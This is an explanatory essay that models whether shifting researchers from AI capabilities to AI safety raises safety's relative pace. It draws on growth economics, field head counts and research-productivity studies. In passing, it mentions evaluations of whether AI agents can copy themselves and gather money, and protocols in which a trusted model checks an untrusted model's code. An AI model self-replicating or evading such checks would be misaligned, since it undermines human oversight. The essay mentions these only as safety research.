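# Whether Shifting Researchers Between AI Capabilities and AI Safety Changes Their Relative Pace

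## What does it mean for safety to gain on capabilities?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into capabilities research, which aims mainly to make AI systems do more or do it more cheaply, and safety research, which aims mainly to reduce their risks. Capabilities research employs many times more people, but both fields need people who can program, train neural networks and run experiments on them, so a researcher can often move from one to the other. Training programmes, funders and career advisers encourage moves towards safety, reasoning that each move helps twice because it adds a researcher to the smaller field and takes one from the larger. Whether it does help twice depends on several things that this reasoning leaves out, such as who takes the vacant job.

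The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers designed in 2017, is a clear example of capabilities research, since nearly all of today's language models use it. Another is FlashAttention, a 2022 technique that runs the transformer's central computation faster and with less memory. It doesn't make a model more capable by itself, but it allows more training on the same budget. In safety research, the evaluation group METR tested in 2023 whether AI agents could copy themselves to new computers and gather money without human help. That same year, Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, developed procedures in which a weaker but trusted model checks the code that a stronger, untrusted model writes.

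Some work fits both descriptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers developed the method partly as alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue what their makers intend. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for, including ChatGPT. A definition based on the main aim of the work has to classify such cases by the researchers' intentions, which outsiders can only guess at, and this problem affects every count of the two fields.

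### Differential progress

The hope that safety will gain on capabilities is a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). If a technology has large commercial potential, he thought, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from building it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore argued that they should try to hold back dangerous technologies and bring helpful ones forward, above all any that protect people against the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means speeding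 up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying weapons. On this view, work that advances attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a country one trusts is doing it.

The order in which a danger and the defence against it arrive might matter more than the total speed of research. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. If all research runs twice as fast, they arrive in years five and six, which shortens the exposure to one year but does not remove it. If the defence arrives first, there is no exposure at any speed.

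Bostrom used this reasoning to put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hurry. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the principle within AI. There it becomes differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge faster than, or ahead of, the knowledge that creates the danger.

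The principle is harder to apply to AI than to vaccines and weapons because the same people, tools and results serve both safety and capabilities. Some safety knowledge also cannot come first, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. That part of safety research can at best come soon after the model is built, and delaying the model's wide release may help more than giving safety research a head start.

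### Ratio, date and amount

Here, a field's pace is the yearly growth rate of its stock of useful results. The relative pace is the pace of safety research divided by the pace of capabilities research. "Safety gains on capabilities" most naturally means that this ratio rises. But a researcher's move could also change when dangerous capabilities arrive, or how much safety work exists by then. People who argue about such moves often differ in which of these three effects they have in mind.

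An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives once the stock of capabilities results reaches 6.2 times its current size, which takes ten years at 20 per cent growth a year.

| Case | Capabilities pace | Safety pace | Relative pace | Danger arrives | Safety stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | year 10 | 2.6 times today's |
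| Both fields slow by half | 10% | 5% | 0.50 | year 19 | 2.5 times |
| Safety speeds up now | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | year 10 | 4.0 times |
| Safety speeds up after year 8 | 20% | 10%, then 15% | 0.50, then 0.75 | year 10 | 2.8 times |
| Both speed up, safety by more | 24% | 18% | 0.75 | year 8.5 | 4.1 times |

When both fields slow by half, the danger comes nine years later, but safety research has got no further by then than it would have without the slowdown. In general, as long as both paces stay constant, the growth in the safety stock by the time capabilities reach a given level depends only on the relative pace. The nine years can still be valuable because some protections require time rather than research. Legislatures have to pass laws, and regulators have to hire people who understand what they are regulating.

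A safety field that speeds up after year 8 reaches the same relative pace as one that speeds up now, but it has only two years at that pace and ends with 2.8 times today's results instead of 4.0. Measuring relative pace in year 9 would not reveal this difference. In the last case in the table, both the relative pace and the amount of results improve, but the danger arrives a year and a half sooner. Someone who thinks more research results are what is needed should welcome that, but not someone who thinks governments need more time to act.

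Safety research can succeed even if it stays smaller and slower than capabilities research, as long as it has made enough progress by the time it is needed. A much smaller field could manage this if its problem takes fewer or easier insights, or if it gets more from capabilities research than it contributes. Nobody knows how large the safety problem is.

### Counting the two fields

The usual figure for the size of the safety field comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) across 67 active organisations in technical research, and 500 across 49 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. (An FTE is one person's full-time work, or several part-timers adding up to it.) For 2022 McAleese had estimated 300 and 100. For the newer figures, he listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles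 and publications, and made what he describes as an intuitive guess for each.

This count covers only people at organisations known for safety work. It leaves out university researchers who split their week evenly between language-model benchmarks and alignment, as well as most Chinese institutes. Readers who knew particular groups found both undercounts and overcounts. The count lists 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone there put the number nearer 18. It lists 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks of very advanced AI.

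One commenter on McAleese's analysis noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the present figure should probably also be 50 to 100 per cent higher, at 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that part of the revision comes from a change of method. The new version assigns each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This weakens the commenter's inference. It also means that the growth rate McAleese fitted to technical FTEs, 21 per cent a year, is probably too low, because the figures for the early years look too high.

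The estimates differ most for the leading AI companies. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a live report from the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, attributes the number in its title to Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. That is about eight times McAleese's total, and it includes the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, write the specification for how models should behave and carry out investigations. Both numbers could be right, because McAleese was looking for people who work full-time on advancing technical safety, and much of what Kolter described is the daily work of keeping a product within its rules.

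The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI companies focus on safety and remarked that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The figure circulating from that estimate is 373 people at four companies, or about 3.4 per cent of staff, with some 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The staff total presumably includes sales staff and lawyers, so safety's share of researchers is likely to be higher than 3.4 per cent.

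The number of people doing capabilities research is even less certain, because the companies do not publish a breakdown of their staff by purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for companies to report, none of which is a head count: how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Publication counts are a poor substitute for head counts because companies differ so much in what they choose to publish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collected 59 research posts from OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, and 233 papers from DeepMind in an index that begins only in 2023.

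Conference papers are a better measure of the research community as a whole. In a 2026 project, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, and sorted them by subject. It labelled 2,328, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which came too late in the year. The count leaves out blog posts, company reports and workshop papers, where a good deal of safety research appears. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about controlling untrusted models, the subject of Redwood's procedures.

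Safety's share of papers has multiplied by 25, but safety may be falling behind capabilities in head count. Another commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that the capabilities field grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year. The figure for technical safety is 21 per cent. Part of the explanation is that most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers who would not appear on a list like McAleese's. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 whose full text was available had one. The head count therefore probably understates how fast safety work is expanding, though the paper count may overstate it because "safety" has become a more attractive word to put in an abstract.

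The ratio of other papers to safety papers depends heavily on the period and on what counts as safety. There are 11 other papers for every safety paper at the 2026 conferences, and 23 over all eight years. A stricter reader might object that alignment training (457 papers) is largely product development, and that adversarial robustness (298), the study of inputs designed to fool a model, is an old branch of machine learning with a new label. Excluding those two groups reduces safety's share over the whole period from 4.2 to 2.8 per cent. The largest group is interpretability (657), the study of what goes on inside a network. Excluding it as well reduces the share to 1.6 per cent, or 60 other papers for each remaining safety paper. The ratio for company staff is within this range, at about 28 to one.

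### What a move sets going

The worked examples use illustrative figures of 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, since no count is definitive. The 1,000 is close to McAleese's total, but the 20,000 is not based on any count.

Now suppose 100 people move from capabilities to safety. Safety grows by 10 per cent and capabilities research shrinks by half of one per cent, purely because the fields differ in size. This difference is the main reason to expect a move to have more effect by adding to safety than by taking away from capabilities. These percentages don't measure pace, because a field with 10 per cent more people does not necessarily advance 10 per cent faster.

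When 100 researchers move from capabilities to safety, safety research may gain less than 100 people's output, at least for a while, if their knowledge does not carry over to the new work. Capabilities research may also lose less than 100 people's output, because their old employers will advertise the vacancies. If new hires and remaining colleagues make up 90 per cent of the lost work, the loss is only 10 people's output. Some safety research also advances capabilities, as human feedback did by making AI systems more useful. If each of the 100 contributes a tenth as much to capabilities in this way as an average capabilities researcher, together they replace the missing 10 people's output. The dangerous capability then arrives on the same date as before, and any benefit from the move has to come from the extra safety research.

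## How can the effect of moving a researcher be calculated?

Whether a move helps twice depends on how much faster 1,100 safety researchers make progress than 1,000, and how much slower 19,900 capabilities researchers make progress than 20,000. Economists who study growth calculate this with a research production function, a formula that gives a field's new results from the number of its researchers and the results it already has. The usual version comes from Charles Jones's *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), which modified an earlier model whose predictions did not fit the record of the industrialised countries. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, treats Jones's formula as the starting point of the subject.

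### The research production function

The simplest assumption is that every researcher finds the same number of new results each year. A field's yearly output is then θ · L, where L is the number of researchers and θ (theta) is the constant number of results each one finds per year. Jones's formula adds two corrections.

One adjustment is for duplication. Two people who work on the same problem often find the same thing, and this happens more often as a field grows. The formula accounts for this by raising L, the number of researchers, to a power λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many results. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more. Jones and Vollrath, in *Introduction to Economic Growth*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect and compare it to traffic, where each driver slows all the others by an amount too small to notice.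 Researchers' effect on their field is similarly hard for them to see. With λ at 0.5, adding a researcher of average ability raises the field's total by only half of what that researcher produces, because colleagues would have found the rest anyway.

The other correction is for the results that a field already has, A. Old results can help with new ones, as calculus and the laser did, or they can leave only the harder problems unsolved. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares the second possibility to a pond in which each fish is harder to catch than the last. The formula multiplies output by A raised to a power φ (phi), which is positive if the help outweighs the depletion, negative if the depletion outweighs the help, and zero if they cancel out. The whole function is then

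new results per year = θ · A^φ · L^λ

Dividing by A gives the field's pace:

pace = θ · L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, the pace slows as the stock of results grows, unless the number of researchers grows too. Jones and Vollrath illustrate this with a field that finds 100 new ideas every year, as happens when φ is zero and the number of researchers is fixed. If the field starts with 1,000 ideas, it grows by 10 per cent in the first year. Once it has 2,000, 100 more ideas add only 5 per cent, and at 10,000 they add 1 per cent, although each researcher still finds as many ideas as before. A φ between 0 and 1 slows the decline but does not stop it. With φ at 0.5, a stock four times as large makes each researcher twice as productive, but the field would need four times the output to keep up its pace.

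Jones modified a model by Paul Romer in which φ equals 1. In that case the stock of results drops out of the second formula, so adding researchers makes the pace permanently faster. Jones rejected this assumption because the number of researchers in rich countries had risen greatly while their economies kept growing at about the same rate. Measured values of φ differ widely between fields, but most are well below 1.

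Applying the formula to AI requires some idea of what A is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Nobody has a comparable measure for safety research, but the effect of a move doesn't depend much on the choice of scale. Measuring a field's results by the square of A instead of A would double its measured pace, but a move that raised the pace by 5 per cent on one scale would also raise it by 5 per cent on the other.

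### From people to relative pace

On the day after a move, each field has the same results as before, and only the number of researchers has changed. The change in a field's pace depends on the elasticity of that pace with respect to the number of researchers, which is the percentage by which the pace rises when that number rises by one per cent. In Jones's formula this elasticity is λ.

The elasticity can be lower where research needs more than people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) adapt the formula to AI companies by replacing L with a combination of researchers and the computing power for their experiments. They apply λ, which they call a parallelization penalty, to this combination. In one version of their formula, if computing power accounts for 30 per cent of research effort, researchers account for the other 70 per cent. If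 λ is also 0.7, the elasticity with respect to researchers alone is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If researchers can do nothing useful without more computing power, the elasticity is close to zero. It could differ between the two fields, so each needs its own elasticity, e_S for safety and e_C for capabilities.

Suppose m people move. Safety research gains the equivalent of q · m average researchers, where q, the transfer quality, is a mover's output in the new field as a fraction of the average there. Capabilities research loses m people, but new hires and colleagues make up a share r of their work, and the movers' safety research contributes to capabilities as much as k average capabilities researchers would for each person who moved. The net loss is (1 − r − k) · m. Dividing each change by the size of its field and multiplying by the elasticity gives the change in pace. A ratio rises when its top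 rises or its bottom falls, so for small changes the two effects add up:

proportional change in relative pace ≈ e_S · q · m / L_S + e_C · (1 − r − k) · m / L_C

The left-hand term is how much safety research speeds up, and the right-hand term is how much capabilities research slows down. If r and k add up to more than 1, the right-hand term is negative, so capabilities research speeds up after the move.

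In the illustrative base case there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and both elasticities are 0.5. If 100 people move, do as well in safety as the people already there, leave vacancies that nobody fills and contribute nothing further to capabilities, then q is 1 while r and k are 0. Safety research speeds up by 4.9 per cent, capabilities research slows by 0.25 per cent, and the relative pace rises by 5.1 per cent. (The approximate formula gives 5.25 per cent, slightly too much because 10 per cent is not a very small change to the safety field.)

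About 95 per cent of the change comes from the safety side, because that field is much smaller. The two sides would contribute equally only if the movers produced about a twentieth as much in safety as the average researcher there. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| 100 people move, and ... | Safety pace | Capabilities pace | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|
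| base case | +4.9% | −0.25% | +5.1% |
| both elasticities are 0.4 | +3.9% | −0.20% | +4.1% |
| movers produce half the safety average | +2.5% | −0.25% | +2.7% |
| 90 per cent of the lost work is recovered | +4.9% | −0.03% | +4.9% |
| the safety field has 2,000 people | +2.5% | −0.25% | +2.7% |
| the capabilities field has 5,000 people | +4.9% | −1.0% | +5.9% |

Who fills the vacancy has little effect on the total. Even if the old employers recover 90 per cent of the lost work, the relative pace still rises by 4.9 per cent. The movers' skill at safety research and the size of the safety field matter much more, and the field's size is uncertain because counts of it differ by a factor of two.

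Spillovers from safety work to capabilities could in principle outweigh this effect and lower safety's relative pace, but only if the average mover's safety work helped capabilities about as much as 20 capabilities researchers do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have helped that much, but such results are rare.

The elasticity of 0.5 is also an assumption, though a reasonable one for research in general. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses 0.4 for research labour and 0.5 for φ, and reports that these values are consistent with its survey of existing estimates. The survey is not about AI safety, where the elasticity could be higher because the field is young and small, or lower because many people are working on the same few ideas.

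These changes in pace are easier to picture as time. If the pace is otherwise constant, moving 100 people from capabilities to safety shortens ten years of safety work by about 170 days and lengthens five years of capabilities work by about five days. Moving one person shortens the safety work by a little under two days and lengthens the capabilities work by a little over an hour. Each of the other 1,000 safety researchers makes about as small a difference over nearly a decade of work.

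### A faster pace for a while, a higher level for good

These figures describe the pace just after the move. The pace does not stay 4.9 per cent higher, because the additional results make the next proportional gain harder.

Suppose that λ and φ are both 0.5, and that the number of people in the safety field and its stock of results are both growing steadily by 10 per cent a year. Then 100 people join, and the field stays a tenth larger than it would otherwise have been. Solving the production function gives the following path.

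| Years after the move | Pace of safety research | Results compared with no move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | the same |
| 5 | 10.4% | 2.2% more |
| 10 | 10.3% | 3.9% more |
| 20 | 10.2% | 6.3% more |
| 50 | 10.0% | 9.2% more |
| in the long run | 10.0% | 10% more |

Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, because the pace returns to where it was but the field keeps its lead in results. The formula for pace also gives the size of the final lead. The pace is steady only if L^λ and A^(1 − φ) grow at the same rate, so in the long run A is proportional to L^(λ/(1 − φ)). *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) derives the same exponent in slightly different notation. If λ and φ are both 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a field that is 10 per cent larger ends up with 10 per cent more results. With λ still at 0.5, it ends up with 4.9 per cent more if φ is 0,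 and 2.4 per cent more if φ is −1.

The relative pace therefore also returns to its old value. Fifty years after the move, the 100 people would have almost no measurable effect on it, although safety research would have 9 per cent more results because of them. The effect on the pace is temporary, but it can fade slowly. In the lecture *The past and future of economic growth*, Jones recalled an early paper that calculated how long three growth models take to settle down after a change, and found that it can take a very long time. In the example above, the safety field is still visibly faster after twenty years. People who expect the decisive period for AI to be over by then can treat the change in pace as lasting, so the final level hardly matters to them.

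The time saved is also smaller if the field is growing. The 170 days is exact for any value of φ if the field would otherwise have stayed at 1,000 people. If it would have grown by 10 per cent a year, having a tenth more people throughout brings the tenth year's results forward by about 135 days. The field still does about 5 per cent more work every year with the added people, but the work it is spared would have come at the end of the ten years, when the field was largest and would have done that work fastest.

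All this assumes that the field stays a tenth larger. If the movers remain just 100 additional people in a field that grows anyway to 2,700 and later to many thousands, the lead in results peaks at about 2.5 per cent after fourteen years and then shrinks. The lead lasts only if the movers attract or train others, so that later growth starts from a larger base. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models AI safety work at both extremes. In the first model, work done now has no effect on how much others do later. In the second, a 1 per cent increase in all the work done so far remains a 1 per cent increase indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere in between. The second model fits a researcher who goes on to supervise students better than it fits one who works alone.

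### Logarithmic returns

Jones's formula measures results, but people who move to safety usually care about whether the problem gets solved in time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered this question and concluded that returns to research effort are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit. His argument has had considerable influence on how philanthropists and career advisers think about small fields.

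The argument starts with a single problem. Cotton-Barratt assumes that it has some difficulty D, and that researchers solve it completely once they have put in D units of work and not at all before. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. Someone that ignorant should spread their expectations fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude, and give a difficulty between 1,000 and 10,000 units about the same probability as one between 10,000 and 100,000. If the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is

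log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose that making AI safe might take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of the work then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. A field of 1,000 people does 10,000 researcher-years of work in ten years and so has a 50 per cent chance of success. Another 100 people over the same ten years raise this to 51 per cent, or to about 50.5 per cent if half of their work duplicates that of others. If the field were already going to do 100,000 researcher-years of work, the same 100 people would add only a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total work done, so an extra researcher helps a small field more than a large one, as in the formula for relative pace.

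The range of 100 to 1,000,000 is invented, but changing it has a limited effect. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a case where each doubling of resources solves another 10 per cent of the problem. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times easier, but such problems are rare. A problem ten times harder would need a thousand times the resources for the same 10 per cent. The essay concludes that most problems worth considering lie between these two, as long as returns are logarithmic.

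Cotton-Barratt has a different argument for a whole research field, based on the variety of its problems rather than on anyone's ignorance. He assumes that a field has many separate problems, that their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average no more valuable, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest. About as many problems then take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. The second group is worth as much as the first but takes ten times as much work, so if researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in effort brings the same benefit.

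Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considered two other ways of choosing. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work, and returns would again be roughly logarithmic. With no knowledge, they would work on everything at once. He simulated the second case with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, one more unit of work would be worth half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000. In the simulation its value fell only by a factor of 1.4, because problems were running out and researchers could concentrate on those that remained. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubted that this effect matters much in practice, since active fields tend to find new questions faster than they run out of old ones.

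*The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) offers evidence for the law that includes drug approvals, the history of research, and experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. These areas all have many separate successes to count, so they support the argument about whole fields better than the one about a single problem of unknown difficulty. It is not clear which of the two AI safety resembles.

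Jones's formula and the logarithmic law can agree, depending on how results are valued. If there is no duplication and φ is 0.5, Jones's formula implies that doubling all the work ever done in a field makes its stock of results about four times as large. If every fourfold increase in results is worth the same, so is every doubling of work, and returns are logarithmic. But if each result is worth the same, Jones's formula gives rising returns to accumulated work, while the logarithmic law gives steeply falling ones. Which is right for safety depends on how much a larger stock of safety results reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that.

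Career advisers often estimate the value of extra work on a problem by multiplying its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness (how little work others are doing on it). *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this formula is true by definition for any pattern of returns, so it cannot show that extra work is worth more in small fields. That conclusion requires a further assumption, such as logarithmic returns.

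Cotton-Barratt's application to AI safety shows how much the assumption can affect the result. In 2015 he compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The median estimate among colleagues at his institute was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. But they also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total, and thought it was clearer what would help in the early case, which contributed a further factor of 1.5. Multiplying the three numbers makes work on the early problem about three times as valuable as work on the later one. In his other model, where work done now leads to more work later, work on the later problem was instead about 1.5 times as valuable. The estimates came from five to eight people and ranged widely, for example from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work,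 so the exact figures mean little. But the reversal shows that the choice of model matters as much as the shape of the returns.

### Thresholds, teams and sequences

One should expect logarithmic returns when one knows very little about a problem, but people often know more than that. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an uncertain part and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. The first 999 units have no chance of completing the task. Similarly, although nobody had yet spent anything on a covid-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably raised the chance of vaccinating the world, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

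If safety has a threshold of this kind, the value of a move depends on when the field reaches it. Suppose the present field would reach the threshold in exactly ten years, and a field with 100 more people would reach it 170 days sooner. The move makes no difference if the dangerous capability arrives in year 8, when both fields would be too late, or in year 12, when both would be in time. It matters only if the capability arrives during those 170 days, when only the larger field would be ready. Someone who thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years would put the chance of this at about 2 per cent. Uncertainty about the date therefore turns an all-or-nothing effect back into a small but smooth expected gain, much as uncertainty about the difficulty does in Cotton-Barratt's argument.

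Teams can have thresholds too. If an experiment needs eight people with different skills, seven may produce nothing useful until the eighth joins. In Jones's formula, this means λ is above 1 over that range, which he allows. This is a real possibility in safety research, where the organisations on McAleese's list have fewer than ten people each on average, and where some topics, such as controlling untrusted models, have only a handful of conference papers. The formula for relative pace may still be about right when averaged over many movers and teams, because the few people who complete a team make up for those who don't. For an individual, it can be wrong by a large factor in either direction. An engineer who joins seven researchers who have nobody to run their experiments adds far more than 0.05 per cent to the pace of the safety field, while one who starts alone on a project that needs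 eight people may add nothing.

The assumption of logarithmic returns also fails when one problem matters far more than the others. A field that has answered nine of its ten questions may still have made little progress if the tenth contains nearly all of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt warns that his approximation is least reliable at the beginning and the end of a field, and safety research is arguably still near its beginning.

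His arguments about fields also assume that researchers can take up problems in any order. If each step needs the answer to the one before, an easy problem that depends on a hard one has to wait until somebody solves the hard one, and additional people may have little to do. Some safety research has to wait for a long training run to finish or for a more capable model to exist. Suppose that four of the ten years are taken up by steps that extra people cannot speed up. The 100 movers then shorten only the other six years, and the saving falls from 170 days to about 100. The elasticity also falls as the field grows, because each new group of researchers shortens only the work that can be divided among people, and the fixed steps become a larger share of the remaining time.

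## Do fields need ever more researchers to keep up their pace?

When φ is below 1, Jones's formula predicts that a field with a fixed number of researchers will slow down as its results accumulate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests for this pattern in computer chips, crops, medicine and listed companies, and finds it almost everywhere. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept this up for decades, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

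### Measuring research productivity

In their working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. If 1,000 people improve a technology by 10 per cent a year, and it later takes 2,000 people to achieve the same 10 per cent, research productivity has halved. They tested whether research productivity stays constant, as Romer's model, in which φ is 1, predicts.

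They had figures for research spending but not for numbers of researchers, so they divided spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Dividing by consumer prices instead would make research appear to grow whenever scientists' pay rose faster than prices. Using pay also deals with the rival explanation that growing fields have to hire less able people. Someone who earns half the average counts as half a researcher, so hiring weaker people at lower pay does not by itself reduce measured productivity.

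For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of about 40 semiconductor and equipment companies. Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. The fall is 8-fold if they count only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest is on semiconductors, and 26-fold on the broadest definition. Intel's figures alone give a 347-fold fall, which is an overstatement because Intel was tiny in 1971 and most chip research took place elsewhere. Measuring safety research by the growth of a few specialised organisations could likewise overstate the growth in research effort.

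Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on breeding and genetic modification rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, but yields did not grow correspondingly faster. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection, the increase is five- to sevenfold. Cotton is an exception, because on this broader measure its research grew by only 70 per cent and became more productive.

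In medicine, research effort on new drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while approvals per researcher fell by a factor of five. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by publications and results by years of life saved. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. For about ten years before 1985, however, cancer research had been getting more productive.

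Because case studies may be unrepresentative, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also covers listed companies, using sales growth as a rough measure of new ideas. Among 469 companies comparable over three decades, research productivity fell by a factor of nine on average, though it rose in 12 per cent of them. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little. Research productivity has therefore halved about every 13 years.

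All these figures assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1. With λ at 0.75, the yearly decline for chips is 5.1 per cent instead of 6.8, and most of the other declines shrink by a similar proportion.

### What the declines imply for returns

If a field's pace is steady, its long-run returns to research equal the growth rate of its results divided by the growth rate of its number of researchers. Economists call this ratio r. It equals λ/(1 − φ), the exponent that gives the lasting effect of a larger field on its results. Bloom and colleagues report 1 − φ as β (beta), which they calculate by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in results. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Since they set λ to 1, r is 1/β, or about 5.

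| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r | Lasting effect of 10% more researchers on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | +61% |
| Sales of listed companies | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | +9% |
| American economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 | +3% |
| Corn, including crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 | +2% |
| Soybeans, breeding only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 | +1.5% |
| Wheat, breeding only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 | +1.4% |
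| Corn, breeding only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | +1.3% |

There is no value for medicine, because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years and not by a steady percentage.

Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the highest returns. Bloom and colleagues argue that demand for better chips across many industries led companies to keep expanding research on them, which used up the easier improvements sooner. A steep fall in output per researcher can therefore mean that a field has grown quickly, rather than that it has few improvements left to find.

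The values of r also depend on how progress is measured. Doubling the density of transistors makes each one only about 30 per cent narrower, so measuring progress by width would halve r for chips, to 2.5. The choice of wage series matters less. In an online appendix, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation with two other series, and β for the economy fell from 3.4 to about 2.5 while β for chips stayed at 0.2.

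### Patents tell a different story

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from growth rather than observing ideas directly. Fort and colleagues counted patents instead. They matched American patents from 1977 to 2021 to Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers, which let them study how research leads to patents separately from how patents relate to growth.

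Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. When a company's research spending was 10 per cent higher, it had about 2.5 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.7 per cent more at the end (an elasticity of 0.26 rising to 0.48). To check that the added patents were not trivial, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose and fell, but ended above where they started.

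The results differ from those of Bloom and colleagues partly because they cover different companies. Among listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues used, patents per research dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 per cent to 30 per cent, as companies in software, services and wholesale trade gained share.

The evidence from patents is mixed. Fort and colleagues also tested whether the average company produced fewer ideas over time for a given research effort, using 18 combinations of measures and samples. They found a clear decline in only two, but one was the most obvious combination, ordinary patents against research spending. Their elasticities also don't show what would happen if a whole field grew, because a company can use extra research to beat a rival to a patent, which adds to its own count but not to the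 field's.

The link between patents and growth has not weakened. In the late 1970s, companies whose patent stocks grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By the 2010s, the figure was 3.7 points. But the part of companies' growth unrelated to their own patents declined after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest ones have become better at keeping rivals out.

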